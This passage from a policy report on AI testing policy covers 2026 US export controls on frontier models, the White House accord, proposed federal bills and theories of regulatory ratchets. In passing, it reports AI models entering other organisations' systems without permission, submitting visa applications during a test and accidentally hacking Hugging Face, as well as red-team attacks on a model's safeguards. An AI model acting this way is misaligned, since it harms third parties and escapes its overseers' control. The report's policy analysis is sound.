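The order of events is the strongest evidence that the testing is involuntary in practice. Commerce showed on June 12 that it could remove a model from the market in an evening. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked, and it released the model to the public only after more government testing. The critics include people who disagree about much else. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive order was really setting up an involuntary preapproval system, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 confirmed it.

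Much of this is compatible with the White House's denial, because a company that needs no formal permission may still be afraid to release a model while officials object. Parrillo found the same behaviour among firms that follow non-binding guidance.

Critics such as the Center for American Progress go too far, however, when they describe the export controls as the administration "punishing companies for not complying with its requests". Anthropic does not mention refusing any request, and in the weeks before the launch it had worked with the US government to attack Fable 5's safeguards and look for weaknesses. OpenAI did not refuse either, so neither case shows what would happen to a developer that did.

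A licensing system would also give companies some predictability in return. A drug company that applies for approval knows broadly what evidence it must provide, receives a decision and can then sell the drug unless new problems appear. Anthropic had cooperated with the testers but lost its model three days after launch, because of a technique that, by its account, gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that without a trusted process or proportionate remedies, officials resort to emergency controls and private pressure.

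"De facto requirement" is a better description than "licensing system." It fits what OpenAI did in June and probably fits the position of the other leading US developers, which have as much to lose from a sudden export order. "Licensing system" suggests settled rules, and nobody outside the process can check whether the August framework contains any.

Some of the critics would accept licensing powers if Congress created them. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Bills in Congress now propose versions of these powers.

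### Was Anthropic the target?

Another explanation is that the June action had more to do with Anthropic than with frontier models in general. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after they disagreed over a contract for classified systems. Just Security noted that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models, and that this led some people to suspect the government was targeting the company. If rival models could do the same things, as Anthropic claims, the choice is harder to explain.

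But the administration also restricted OpenAI, which had a classified contract with the Pentagon and no comparable public quarrel with it. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks, after the company fixed the reported weakness, as one would expect if officials were worried about security. Even the Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of retaliating against its enemies, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

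OpenAI received a request before its launch, and some of its customers kept access, whereas Anthropic received an order after its launch, and all of its customers lost access. Timing might explain the difference, since officials could not ask Anthropic to delay a model that was already public. Hostility toward Anthropic might also explain it, and the public evidence cannot settle the matter.

The officials' motive affects what other companies should expect, but perhaps less than it seems. If they were acting on security grounds, any developer whose safeguards fail could be next, and if they were acting out of hostility, developers have a reason to avoid quarrels with the government. Either way, a company has more reason to agree when officials ask to see its next model.

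### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models before release by agreement with their developers. After a slow start, it had worked with its American counterpart to test unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2024. In 2026 it was among the outside groups that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

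British officials have much less power over the companies than American officials do. The leading developers are based in the United States, so the UK could restrict sales at home but could not take a model off the market worldwide. A company that refused testing by the institute would lose some goodwill and the help of skilled testers, so British testing is closer to voluntary in the usual sense.

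The UK's access also depends partly on Washington. The June 12 letter covered all foreign nationals, with no exception for allied governments' testers, so on its face it applied to the British institute's staff. Because the August framework is secret, Conner asks whether it prevents American companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to a model even when the developer wants to provide it.

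## The September 2026 White House accord and the bills in Congress

In September 2026 six AI companies publicly agreed with President Trump to monitor their most powerful models, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work. The agreement carries no penalties. On December 3 the companies accepted deadlines for these steps, the first on December 31. Three proposals from members of Congress would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. None is law, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

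### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of text and one of signatures. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies that signed on September 29 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

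1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
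4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model gets onto the internet during a test, the controls should detect it, and the internal team should find out how it happened and check the repair. The auditor should examine whether the controls and the team worked as intended, and the board committee should hear about the incident. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

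The outside audit may be narrower than it sounds, because the auditor has to assess the company's controls but not necessarily the model. A company whose controls all work could pass and still release a model that helps people make weapons, if its own rules allow that.

The accord seems to have been easy to sign. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The 2023 White House commitments already included outside testing, though a board committee that hears directly from the auditors goes further. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU code, are not among the accord's six signatories.

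The accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). It acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the companies committed to them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

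Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The objection is sound because the four layers specify who checks whom, but not which result is bad enough to stop a release.

### A task force asks for incident reports

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

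The task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

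"Delayed notification" is much vaguer than California's 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents, and no federal AI law requires companies to report them. But the same administration had taken two Anthropic models off the market in June. The largest developers would be unwise to risk finding out how it enforces "not tolerated", so reporting is probably already required of them in practice.

Michael is responsible for building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). A system that broad would have covered OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover.

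The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

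### Deadlines without penalties

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and the White House then published these deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

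The dates let outsiders show that a company is late. Until December, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on its commitments. From January 1, a journalist or a senator can ask each company who its auditor is. The IMF also relies on publicity when assessments are overdue, but it routinely publishes a list of them, which the White House has not promised to do.

A missed deadline could also help officials use powers they already have. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases against firms that broke public promises about privacy. It is uncertain whether breaking the accord would support such a case, especially where a company has promised only to "aim" for something.

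Despite the deadlines, the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and release a new model the next day, before the auditor had examined anything. None of the dated commitments includes publishing the auditor's findings.

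The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards the auditors would check them against. An auditor could use that month to help write better standards, but would then be judging its own advice.

### Three proposals for a federal regulator

All three proposals in Congress would let the government block a launch, which the June executive order did not, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted. Each proposal would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The table draws on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

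| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators based inside the companies |
| **Safety standard** | No binding federal standard | Conditions for approval | Standards set by the government |
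| **Power over release** | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a dangerous model |
| **Stronger state laws** | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find and exploit software flaws without help. The FRONTIER Act would require an independent organisation to evaluate the model, but the developer would not need a licence to release it. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act would apply earliest, with government evaluators testing the model before the developer used it internally and again before release.

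Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It could also improve on that approach, because a statute could give companies a published procedure and a decision they could challenge in court.

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would probably have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

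The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The government would need some of that time to write standards and hire evaluators. The emergency power would offer some protection in the meantime, but officials would have to decide which models to halt without results from the act's regular tests.

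### Which duties would be new

The FRONTIER Act is closest to what the leading companies already do. They use outside evaluators, and the accord commits its signatories to hiring auditors. The Act would mainly prevent companies from dropping the practice and allow the government to act on a bad result.

The MONITOR Act would turn an occasional request to hold back a model into a standing duty. OpenAI disliked the request it received in June and may oppose this change. Anthropic has drafted its own bill and supports a power to block unsafe releases.

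Parts of the SAFE AI Act also build on existing practice, since CAISI already tests unreleased models. But government evaluators inside every covered company and government testing before internal use would be new.

Limits on capability growth would go against recent company practice, since in February Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause training. The industry may since have become more open to limits. In the week the draft appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. But it is much easier for a company to support standards in general than to accept a regulator's limit that it dislikes.

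Consumer and AI safety groups want the government to set the standards and make independent audits compulsory. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what they want on standards. The FRONTIER Act would leave them dissatisfied, because without a binding standard, an evaluator who reports a danger cannot say that the company has broken a rule.

### State laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act

The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from July. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) wrote that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Trahan led the original bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the revised one.

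The most important change is that the revised bill would not preempt, or override, stronger state laws. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois could therefore remain in force. Illinois, for example, could keep its compulsory audits even if Congress passed a weaker requirement.

Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national standard. A developer releases the same model in every state, and describing it in several slightly different reports adds little safety. But the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so if it overrode state laws, it could leave the public with less protection. Preemption would be easier to justify in a bill as strict as the SAFE AI Act.

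None of the three proposals includes preemption, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The omission may be why the FRONTIER Act lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte, who has long favoured a national standard, though Trahan says they are still talking.

The proposals have little time left in this Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed by January 3 lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help because nearly all the sponsors are Democrats. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Trump has resisted new AI safety rules. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor, which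 helps but is far from enough.

### Who would do the testing

The accord and all three proposals depend on people who can judge frontier models and do not work for the companies that make them. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited services in this market, so she would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors, but it is still a good question. The accord's four layers require the auditor to be independent and set no minimum level of experience, whereas EU law sets one for the testers who attack banks' systems.

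An auditor accredited for one kind of AI audit would not necessarily have the skills for another. The international standard ISO 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor who can check whether a company follows its procedures may not know how to test whether a model can break out of a test environment. Many people with that skill work for AI companies, or recently did, which makes it harder to find independent auditors.

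Finding auditors for six companies is a small problem compared with certifying roughly 100,000 suppliers, as the Pentagon wanted to do, but the bills would increase the demand. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would need enough independent organisations to evaluate every covered model, and the SAFE AI Act would need government staff inside each company.

CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month through May 2026. If six developers each produced four new models a year, and CAISI had to test every model before internal use and again before release, it would have to do 48 evaluations a year, about twice its past rate. It would also have to supply evaluators to work inside the companies, competing for staff with employers that can pay far more.

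The effect of a shortage of testers would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If companies could release models once a fixed review period had passed, a backlog would let them legally release untested models, and the public might wrongly assume that the government had found those models safe. If companies had to wait for approval, a backlog would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Officials would then come under pressure to grant waivers or approve models after a superficial check. GAO had a similar concern about the Pentagon's certification scheme, which it feared frequent waivers would undermine.

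The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would give CAISI time to recruit, but only if Congress provided the money at the start. The accord's signatories, by contrast, agreed on December 3 to hire auditors by December 31, which left four weeks for any company that had not already started looking.

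## Whether requirements tighten, stall or loosen

If Congress made testing of frontier models compulsory, later governments could tighten the requirement, leave it alone or loosen it. All three have happened in banking, cybersecurity and AI. Authorities have loosened several requirements within a few years, though usually without making them voluntary again. The requirements that disappeared fastest were based on an executive order, a contract clause or an official's letter rather than a statute.

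### Higgs's argument for a policy ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (2012, first published in 1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs makes the best-known argument that government powers grow more easily than they shrink. He argues that the US government grew in spurts during wars and depressions. It shrank after each crisis but, according to the passage quoted in Reason's *Big Government*, stayed larger than it would have been if its earlier rate of growth had continued. Suppose government spending is 10% of the economy and rising by one percentage point a decade. A war pushes it to 30%, and ten years later it has fallen to 15%. The ratchet is the four-point difference between that 15% and the 11% that the old trend would have produced.

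*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) gives several reasons why governments do not shrink all the way back after a crisis. Some emergency agencies keep operating, some emergency laws stay in force, and court rulings from the crisis become precedents. Officials also reuse old designs, as President Franklin Roosevelt did when he modelled his 1942 labour board on one from World War I. Above all, the public gets used to a larger government. But Higgs does not think a crisis alone is enough to make government grow. In the depression of the 1890s unemployment reached 18%, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he thought the Constitution left it to local governments and charity.

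Economists who looked for this pattern in government spending found limited evidence of it. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending*, found that US federal spending since 1800 seemed to ratchet up after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. Once Holcombe allowed for war-related spending and for how closely each year's spending tends to resemble the last, only World War I and the Depression clearly stood out. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, studied Sweden and the UK since the early 19th century. They found some evidence of a ratchet in the UK but concluded that ratchets were not a general cause of government growth.

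Sweden is a disputed case. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that it avoided both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2014) that Sweden had spent almost as heavily on staying out of the wars as other countries had on fighting them. World War II raised the Swedish government's share of national output by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that this spike did not push Sweden off its longer-run trend. Cowen's answer is stronger because Higgs's claim is about what remains after the crisis.

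In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), Higgs complains that economists test his idea only on spending, when the more important legacies are institutions and beliefs. His complaint is fair, but including those legacies makes the theory hard to test because there is no agreed measure of government power. Individual rules are easier to judge, since anyone can check whether a duty still exists and whether it has become stricter.

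### Why rules can weaken after a crisis

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee (2012) expects almost the opposite of a ratchet for financial rules. He describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" much like the cycle in Feldberg's testimony, and attributes it to investors being numerous and poorly organised while the financial industry is cohesive and well funded. A crash gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise investors and pass a law. When the crisis fades, regulators carry out the law half-heartedly, and legislators eventually weaken it. Coffee (2018) wrote that stress testing may have been the most useful part of the Dodd-Frank Act, and that its rollback was predictable.

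*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) found a similar pattern in ten famous financial booms and busts since the 18th century. Governments generally loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. The cycle can be very slow. After the South Sea Bubble of 1720, the British Parliament banned new joint-stock companies that lacked its approval, and it repealed the ban only in 1825, under intense lobbying at the height of the next bubble. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fitted the pattern least well, and Dagher wonders whether strong institutions can dampen the cycle.

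Higgs and Coffee may both be right, because they describe measures with different beneficiaries. Military spending enriched defence contractors, who then lobbied for more of it. Protection against financial crises has no such lobby, which is why Coffee calls it a "political orphan". A requirement should therefore last longer if an organised group profits from it, though this is not guaranteed. The firms that certify defence suppliers had a strong interest in keeping certification compulsory, but the Pentagon suspended the requirement because of its cost to the suppliers, who are far more numerous.

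### How a good result can raise the next target

The incentive ratchet can operate without any change in the law. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* recounts that it was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning. If a factory beat its target, planners raised the target for later years. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models a firm that weighs today's reward against harder targets in future.

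Suppose a factory's target and usual output are both 100 units, and one year it makes 110. The planner moves each new target halfway from the old target to the latest output, so the next target is 105. If output then returns to 100 and stays there, the factory misses its target by 5 units, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, for shortfalls that add up to 10 units. If the penalty per unit for missing the target equals the bonus per unit for beating it, the factory eventually loses the whole bonus.

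Weitzman's planner follows a known formula. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) considers a planner who cannot promise how it will use what it learns. The following example applies the paper's model to invented numbers.

A planner pays a factory $10,000 for each machine it makes above a quota. Only the factory knows whether it is efficient. An efficient factory profits most by making 20 machines a year, which costs it $100,000. It could make 10 for $25,000. An inefficient factory profits most by making 10, which costs it $50,000. The planner starts with a quota of 5 so that even an inefficient factory can cover its costs.

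If an efficient factory makes 20 machines in the first year, the planner pays for the 15 above its quota of 5, and the factory earns a profit of $50,000. But the planner now knows the factory is efficient and raises the quota to 10. The next 20 machines bring in $100,000, which only covers their cost. If the factory instead makes 10 machines in the first year, the planner cannot tell that it is efficient and leaves the quota at 5.

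| What the efficient factory does | First-year profit | Second-year profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 20 machines, and the planner raises the quota | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Makes 10 machines, then 20 under the same quota | $25,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Makes 20 machines each year, after a credible promise not to raise the quota | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Without the promise, the factory would give up $25,000 in the first year by hiding its ability and gain $50,000 in the second. It would reveal its ability only if it valued second-year profit less than half as much as first-year profit. The planner could also offer a first-year bonus of $15,000 per machine, which would raise the cost of hiding to about $56,000, more than the factory would gain.

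A planner never loses by being able to make binding promises, because it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. But Freixas and colleagues explain why such promises are rare. The planner can change its mind, its successor may not feel bound, and new information may make the promise look foolish. They also cite work by Bengt Holmström showing that a known procedure for revising targets can be better than a target that never changes. An overseer can therefore take good results into account, but firms need to know in advance how it will use them.

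The evidence that this ratchet changes behaviour is mixed. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine yearly surveys of managers and found that companies raise targets after good results. But the managers who had done well found their next targets easier, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found a substantial ratchet effect in an experiment, but it nearly disappeared when employers and workers had to compete. Competition may not help a regulated company in this way, since the company cannot switch to a rival regulator.

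US bank stress tests give banks the opposite incentive, because a better result lowers a bank's capital requirement. The ratchet is more relevant where officials base a rule on what the best firms already do. A company that expects such a rule has a reason to do less while a scheme is still voluntary. The EU based its 12-week minimum for simulated cyberattacks on experience with earlier tests, and California legally required safety frameworks like those the leading AI companies already had.

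### How the cases compare

The years in the table run from the start of each scheme to its first binding duty. The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent to include.

| Case | Starting status | Trigger | Years to a binding rule | Route | Later loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US bank stress tests** | Compulsory emergency test, 2009 | 2008 financial crisis | 0, with a permanent law after 1 | Regulators, then statute | Fewer banks since 2018; no qualitative objection since 2020 |
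| **IMF assessments** | Voluntary, 1999 | 2008 financial crisis | 11 | IMF board decision | Longer cycle for Poland, but more countries covered |
| **Climate tests** | Trials without capital effects, 2021–2023 | None | No capital rule | Written expectations in the UK and EU | US regulators withdrew their principles in 2025 |
| **Simulated cyberattacks in the EU** | Largely voluntary, 2018 | Risk of a patchwork of national schemes | About 7 | EU law | Some firms may use their own testers |
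| **NIST framework** | Voluntary, 2014 | Failed Senate bill | 3 for federal agencies; still voluntary for private firms | Executive order | Nothing major |
| **Defence supplier certification** | Planned as compulsory, 2020, to replace unchecked self-assessment | Doubts about suppliers' own claims | About 5 | Contract clauses | Pentagon suspended outside certification in 2026 |
| **Power grid security** | Voluntary, 2003 | 2003 blackout | 4 to 5 | Statute, then regulator's approval | Nothing major; coverage grew |
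| **Pipeline security** | Voluntary, 2011 | 2021 ransomware attack | 10 | Emergency directives | Operators gained a choice of methods in 2022 |
| **AI companies' safety promises** | Voluntary, 2023 | No single disaster | 2 in the EU, 2½ in California | Statutes | New York cut duties and penalties before its law took effect |
| **US reporting duty for AI developers** | Binding order, 2023 | No single disaster | 0 | Executive order | President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
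| **US government testing of AI models** | Voluntary, 2024 | Export controls in 2026 | Still voluntary in law, but hard to refuse after about 2 | Official pressure | Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks |

The idea that requirements only ever tighten is clearly wrong. The US reporting duty disappeared completely, and so did the American climate principles.

A weaker version, closer to Higgs's, fits several cases. In two of them, the authorities relaxed the rules but kept the basic duty. The Federal Reserve's test has become lighter, but large banks still face a compulsory test that did not exist before 2009. Defence suppliers escaped the general requirement for outside certificates but must still post their scores.

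How a requirement was imposed seems to affect how easily it can be removed. Officials ended the reporting duty and suspended supplier certification without a vote in Congress, but raising the Dodd-Frank Act's size threshold required a new law. This is only a tendency, because TSA has kept its temporary pipeline directives in force for five years.

### Crisis, a ready method and a standing office

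A crisis came before the binding rules for bank stress tests, IMF assessments, the grid and pipelines. Crises seem to make lawmakers and officials willing to act, but a crisis is not always enough, since the IMF programme also began after one and was voluntary at first. Binding rules can also come without a crisis, as the EU's rules on simulated cyberattacks and California's AI law did.

The availability of a method that officials could quickly adopt explains more of the cases. The IMF had 11 years of assessments to build on, the EU copied most of TIBER-EU, and TSA told pipeline companies to measure themselves against its existing guidelines. Even the emergency bank test of 2009 drew on the banks' own data and modelling. Climate tests lacked a reliable method, and they never became capital requirements. But the NIST framework has been ready since 2014 and is still voluntary for private firms,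 so a good method is not enough either.

The third candidate is a permanent office that runs the tests, which can retain staff and experience when political interest fades. CAISI's voluntary testing continued after the change of president in 2025, while the reporting duty, whose detailed rule was still unfinished, ended. But the Fed dropped its climate work despite being as permanent as any American regulator. Causation can also run the other way, because governments create and fund offices to run requirements they already intend to keep.

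A ready method looks close to necessary for a rule that works from the start, and a crisis mostly affects the timing. The argument for a standing office is weaker. These conclusions are judgements, because there are only 11 cases and several possible causes that often occur together.

### Why the cases cannot show how often pilots harden

Most of the schemes in the table became binding at least in part, but that is weak evidence that the next one will. People write about schemes that became important, and schemes often become important by becoming binding. Suppose regulators launch 100 voluntary schemes and ten become binding. A researcher who hears about all ten, but only five of the other 90, would conclude that two-thirds of voluntary schemes become binding, when the true figure is 10%.

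Adding a few known failures, such as the climate tests, does not solve this, because the share of failures then depends on how many the researcher chose to add. Measuring the true share would require a list of every pilot that regulators started in some period, including those that ended without a press release. Dagher's study has the same limitation, because it covers ten of the most infamous crises and so cannot show how often governments loosened financial rules without a disaster.

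The cases are still useful for testing absolute claims. A single revoked duty, however unusual, disproves the claim that requirements never loosen.

### The risk of fixing a test too early

A legislature that writes a new test into law in detail may find its mistakes hard to correct. The clearest example is the outdated stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A capital requirement based on the first climate tests could have created the same problem.

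One remedy is for the statute to set the general duty and let a regulator write the technical standard, as the EU did with simulated cyberattacks. Corrections come faster if the regulator can write the standard itself, as TSA can and FERC cannot. But delegation also makes a rule easier to weaken, because a regulator that can improve a test without a new law can often relax it the same way.

### Review dates and sunset clauses

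Legislators can also require officials to review a rule by a certain date. In the UK, ministers who make regulations affecting business must generally provide for a review within five years or explain why one is not appropriate. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) checks the evidence behind these reviews. RPC's *Is regulation working as intended* (2021) reported that departments completed 72% of them on time between 2016 and 2018, but under 40% in the next two years, partly because of the pandemic. RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) counted 47 overdue reviews in May, the same number as the previous December. The energy department had missed two of its own deadlines for clearing its backlog.

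A completed review does not always lead to change. The RPC says in *From review to reform* (2026) that it has seen many reviews make a well-supported case for amending a regulation, but nobody acted on them. Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives*, blame low political rewards and a fear of exposing past failures. Stephen Gibson chairs the RPC, so he knows the problem well but also has an interest in more reviews.

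Australia does much better, completing close to 100% of the reviews it requires. It requires fewer, mainly of regulations with a large economic effect or a poor initial assessment. It also publishes a list of reviews due, and the prime minister's side of government follows up with ministers who are late. Review dates seem to work when someone powerful cares whether officials meet them. Even then, five years is a long time for AI, since a testing rule adopted in 2023 would not be due for review until 2028.

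A sunset clause is stricter, because the rule or agency expires unless legislators renew it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, Colorado passed the first such law for state agencies in 1976 and 36 states had one by 1982, but the results were mixed and some states repealed theirs. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law* reports that states abolished about 13% of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989. Most of the abolished agencies were minor.

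These figures show that sunset reviews can have consequences, but not whether the remaining agencies improved. There is even less evidence on sunsets for individual rules. Cicero Institute's *New Research* notes that earlier studies grouped these with agency sunsets. Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws* found economic gains from agency sunsets, mainly in the first few rounds of review. It found only limited evidence of gains from rule sunsets, which four states adopted.

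If legislators do nothing, a sunset clause ends good rules as well as bad ones, so an industry that dislikes a rule only has to block its renewal. If Coffee is right that public interest fades after a crisis, renewal votes will often come when support for the rule is weakest. A legislature could reduce this risk by putting an expiry date on the detailed test and making the general duty permanent. Firms would then still have a duty to meet if officials missed the deadline for a new test.

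## What early participants gain and lose

A firm that joins a voluntary scheme early has to guess whether the scheme will become binding. If it does, the firm has practice its competitors lack. Otherwise, the firm may have spent money and shown officials its weaknesses for no benefit.

Officials sometimes reward volunteers. Companies that joined an American programme to reduce pollution in the 1990s later faced fewer inspections and enforcement actions. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first AI companies to agree to US government testing, have benefited less. In June 2026 the government restricted models from both companies.

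### Practice, influence and reputation

A firm that starts early may get to shape the standard. California's law, for example, required little that OpenAI and Anthropic were not already doing.

An early firm can also learn while mistakes are cheap, as banks could before EU law made simulated cyberattacks compulsory.

Early participants may not get credit for tests they have already done. The ECB does not promise to count banks' earlier voluntary tests, and an AI company would have a weaker claim than a bank because it replaces its models so often. Reputation with buyers can last longer. Defence suppliers that obtained outside certificates can still show them to customers, even though the Pentagon has suspended the requirement for them.

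### Raising rivals' costs

An early participant may also want the scheme to become compulsory because compliance would hurt its competitors more than itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why raising competitors' costs can be more attractive than driving them out with low prices. A price war costs the large firm money from the first day and pays off only if the rivals leave. Higher costs make rivals cut output or raise prices immediately, so the large firm can profit even if they stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that costs the large firm almost nothing.

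Suppose a large firm and several small ones sell a product for $100. A new rule adds $1 per unit to the large firm's costs and $6 to the small firms' costs, and the price rises to $104. The large firm now earns $3 more on each unit, the small firms earn $2 less, and customers pay $4 more. The large firm gains from such a rule if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost.

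Using a rule to burden rivals fails if customers can easily go elsewhere. An American AI company would gain little from burdening its domestic rivals if their customers could switch to a free foreign model that the rule did not cover.

### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Other firms volunteer to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that cuts pollution just enough to make a campaign for stricter rules not worth the trouble.

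Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $10 million to local residents, but campaigning for it would cost them $4 million, leaving a net gain of $6 million. If the firms voluntarily make cuts worth slightly more than $6 million to the residents, the law would add less than $4 million, so the residents have no reason to campaign. They are slightly better off than if they had campaigned and won, and the firms avoid the remaining cuts and the cost of fighting the campaign.

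If campaigning cost $9 million, however, the firms would need to offer only slightly more than $1 million. The industry has to do less when it is harder for the public to organise.

This bargain helps the public if people can see what they are getting and firms keep their promises. It can harm the public if the cuts are smaller than they look, or if firms reverse them once campaigners stop pressing them. Both are serious risks in AI, because outsiders cannot easily measure how safe a model is, and Anthropic has already dropped a promise to pause training.

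A voluntary scheme may also exist because nothing stronger could pass. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers the possibility that governments use such agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. Such a scheme may be better than nothing, but its existence is not evidence that it works better than a law.

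### The costs of going first

The most obvious loss is money spent preparing for a requirement that never takes effect. Some defence suppliers had already paid for outside certification when the Pentagon suspended it.

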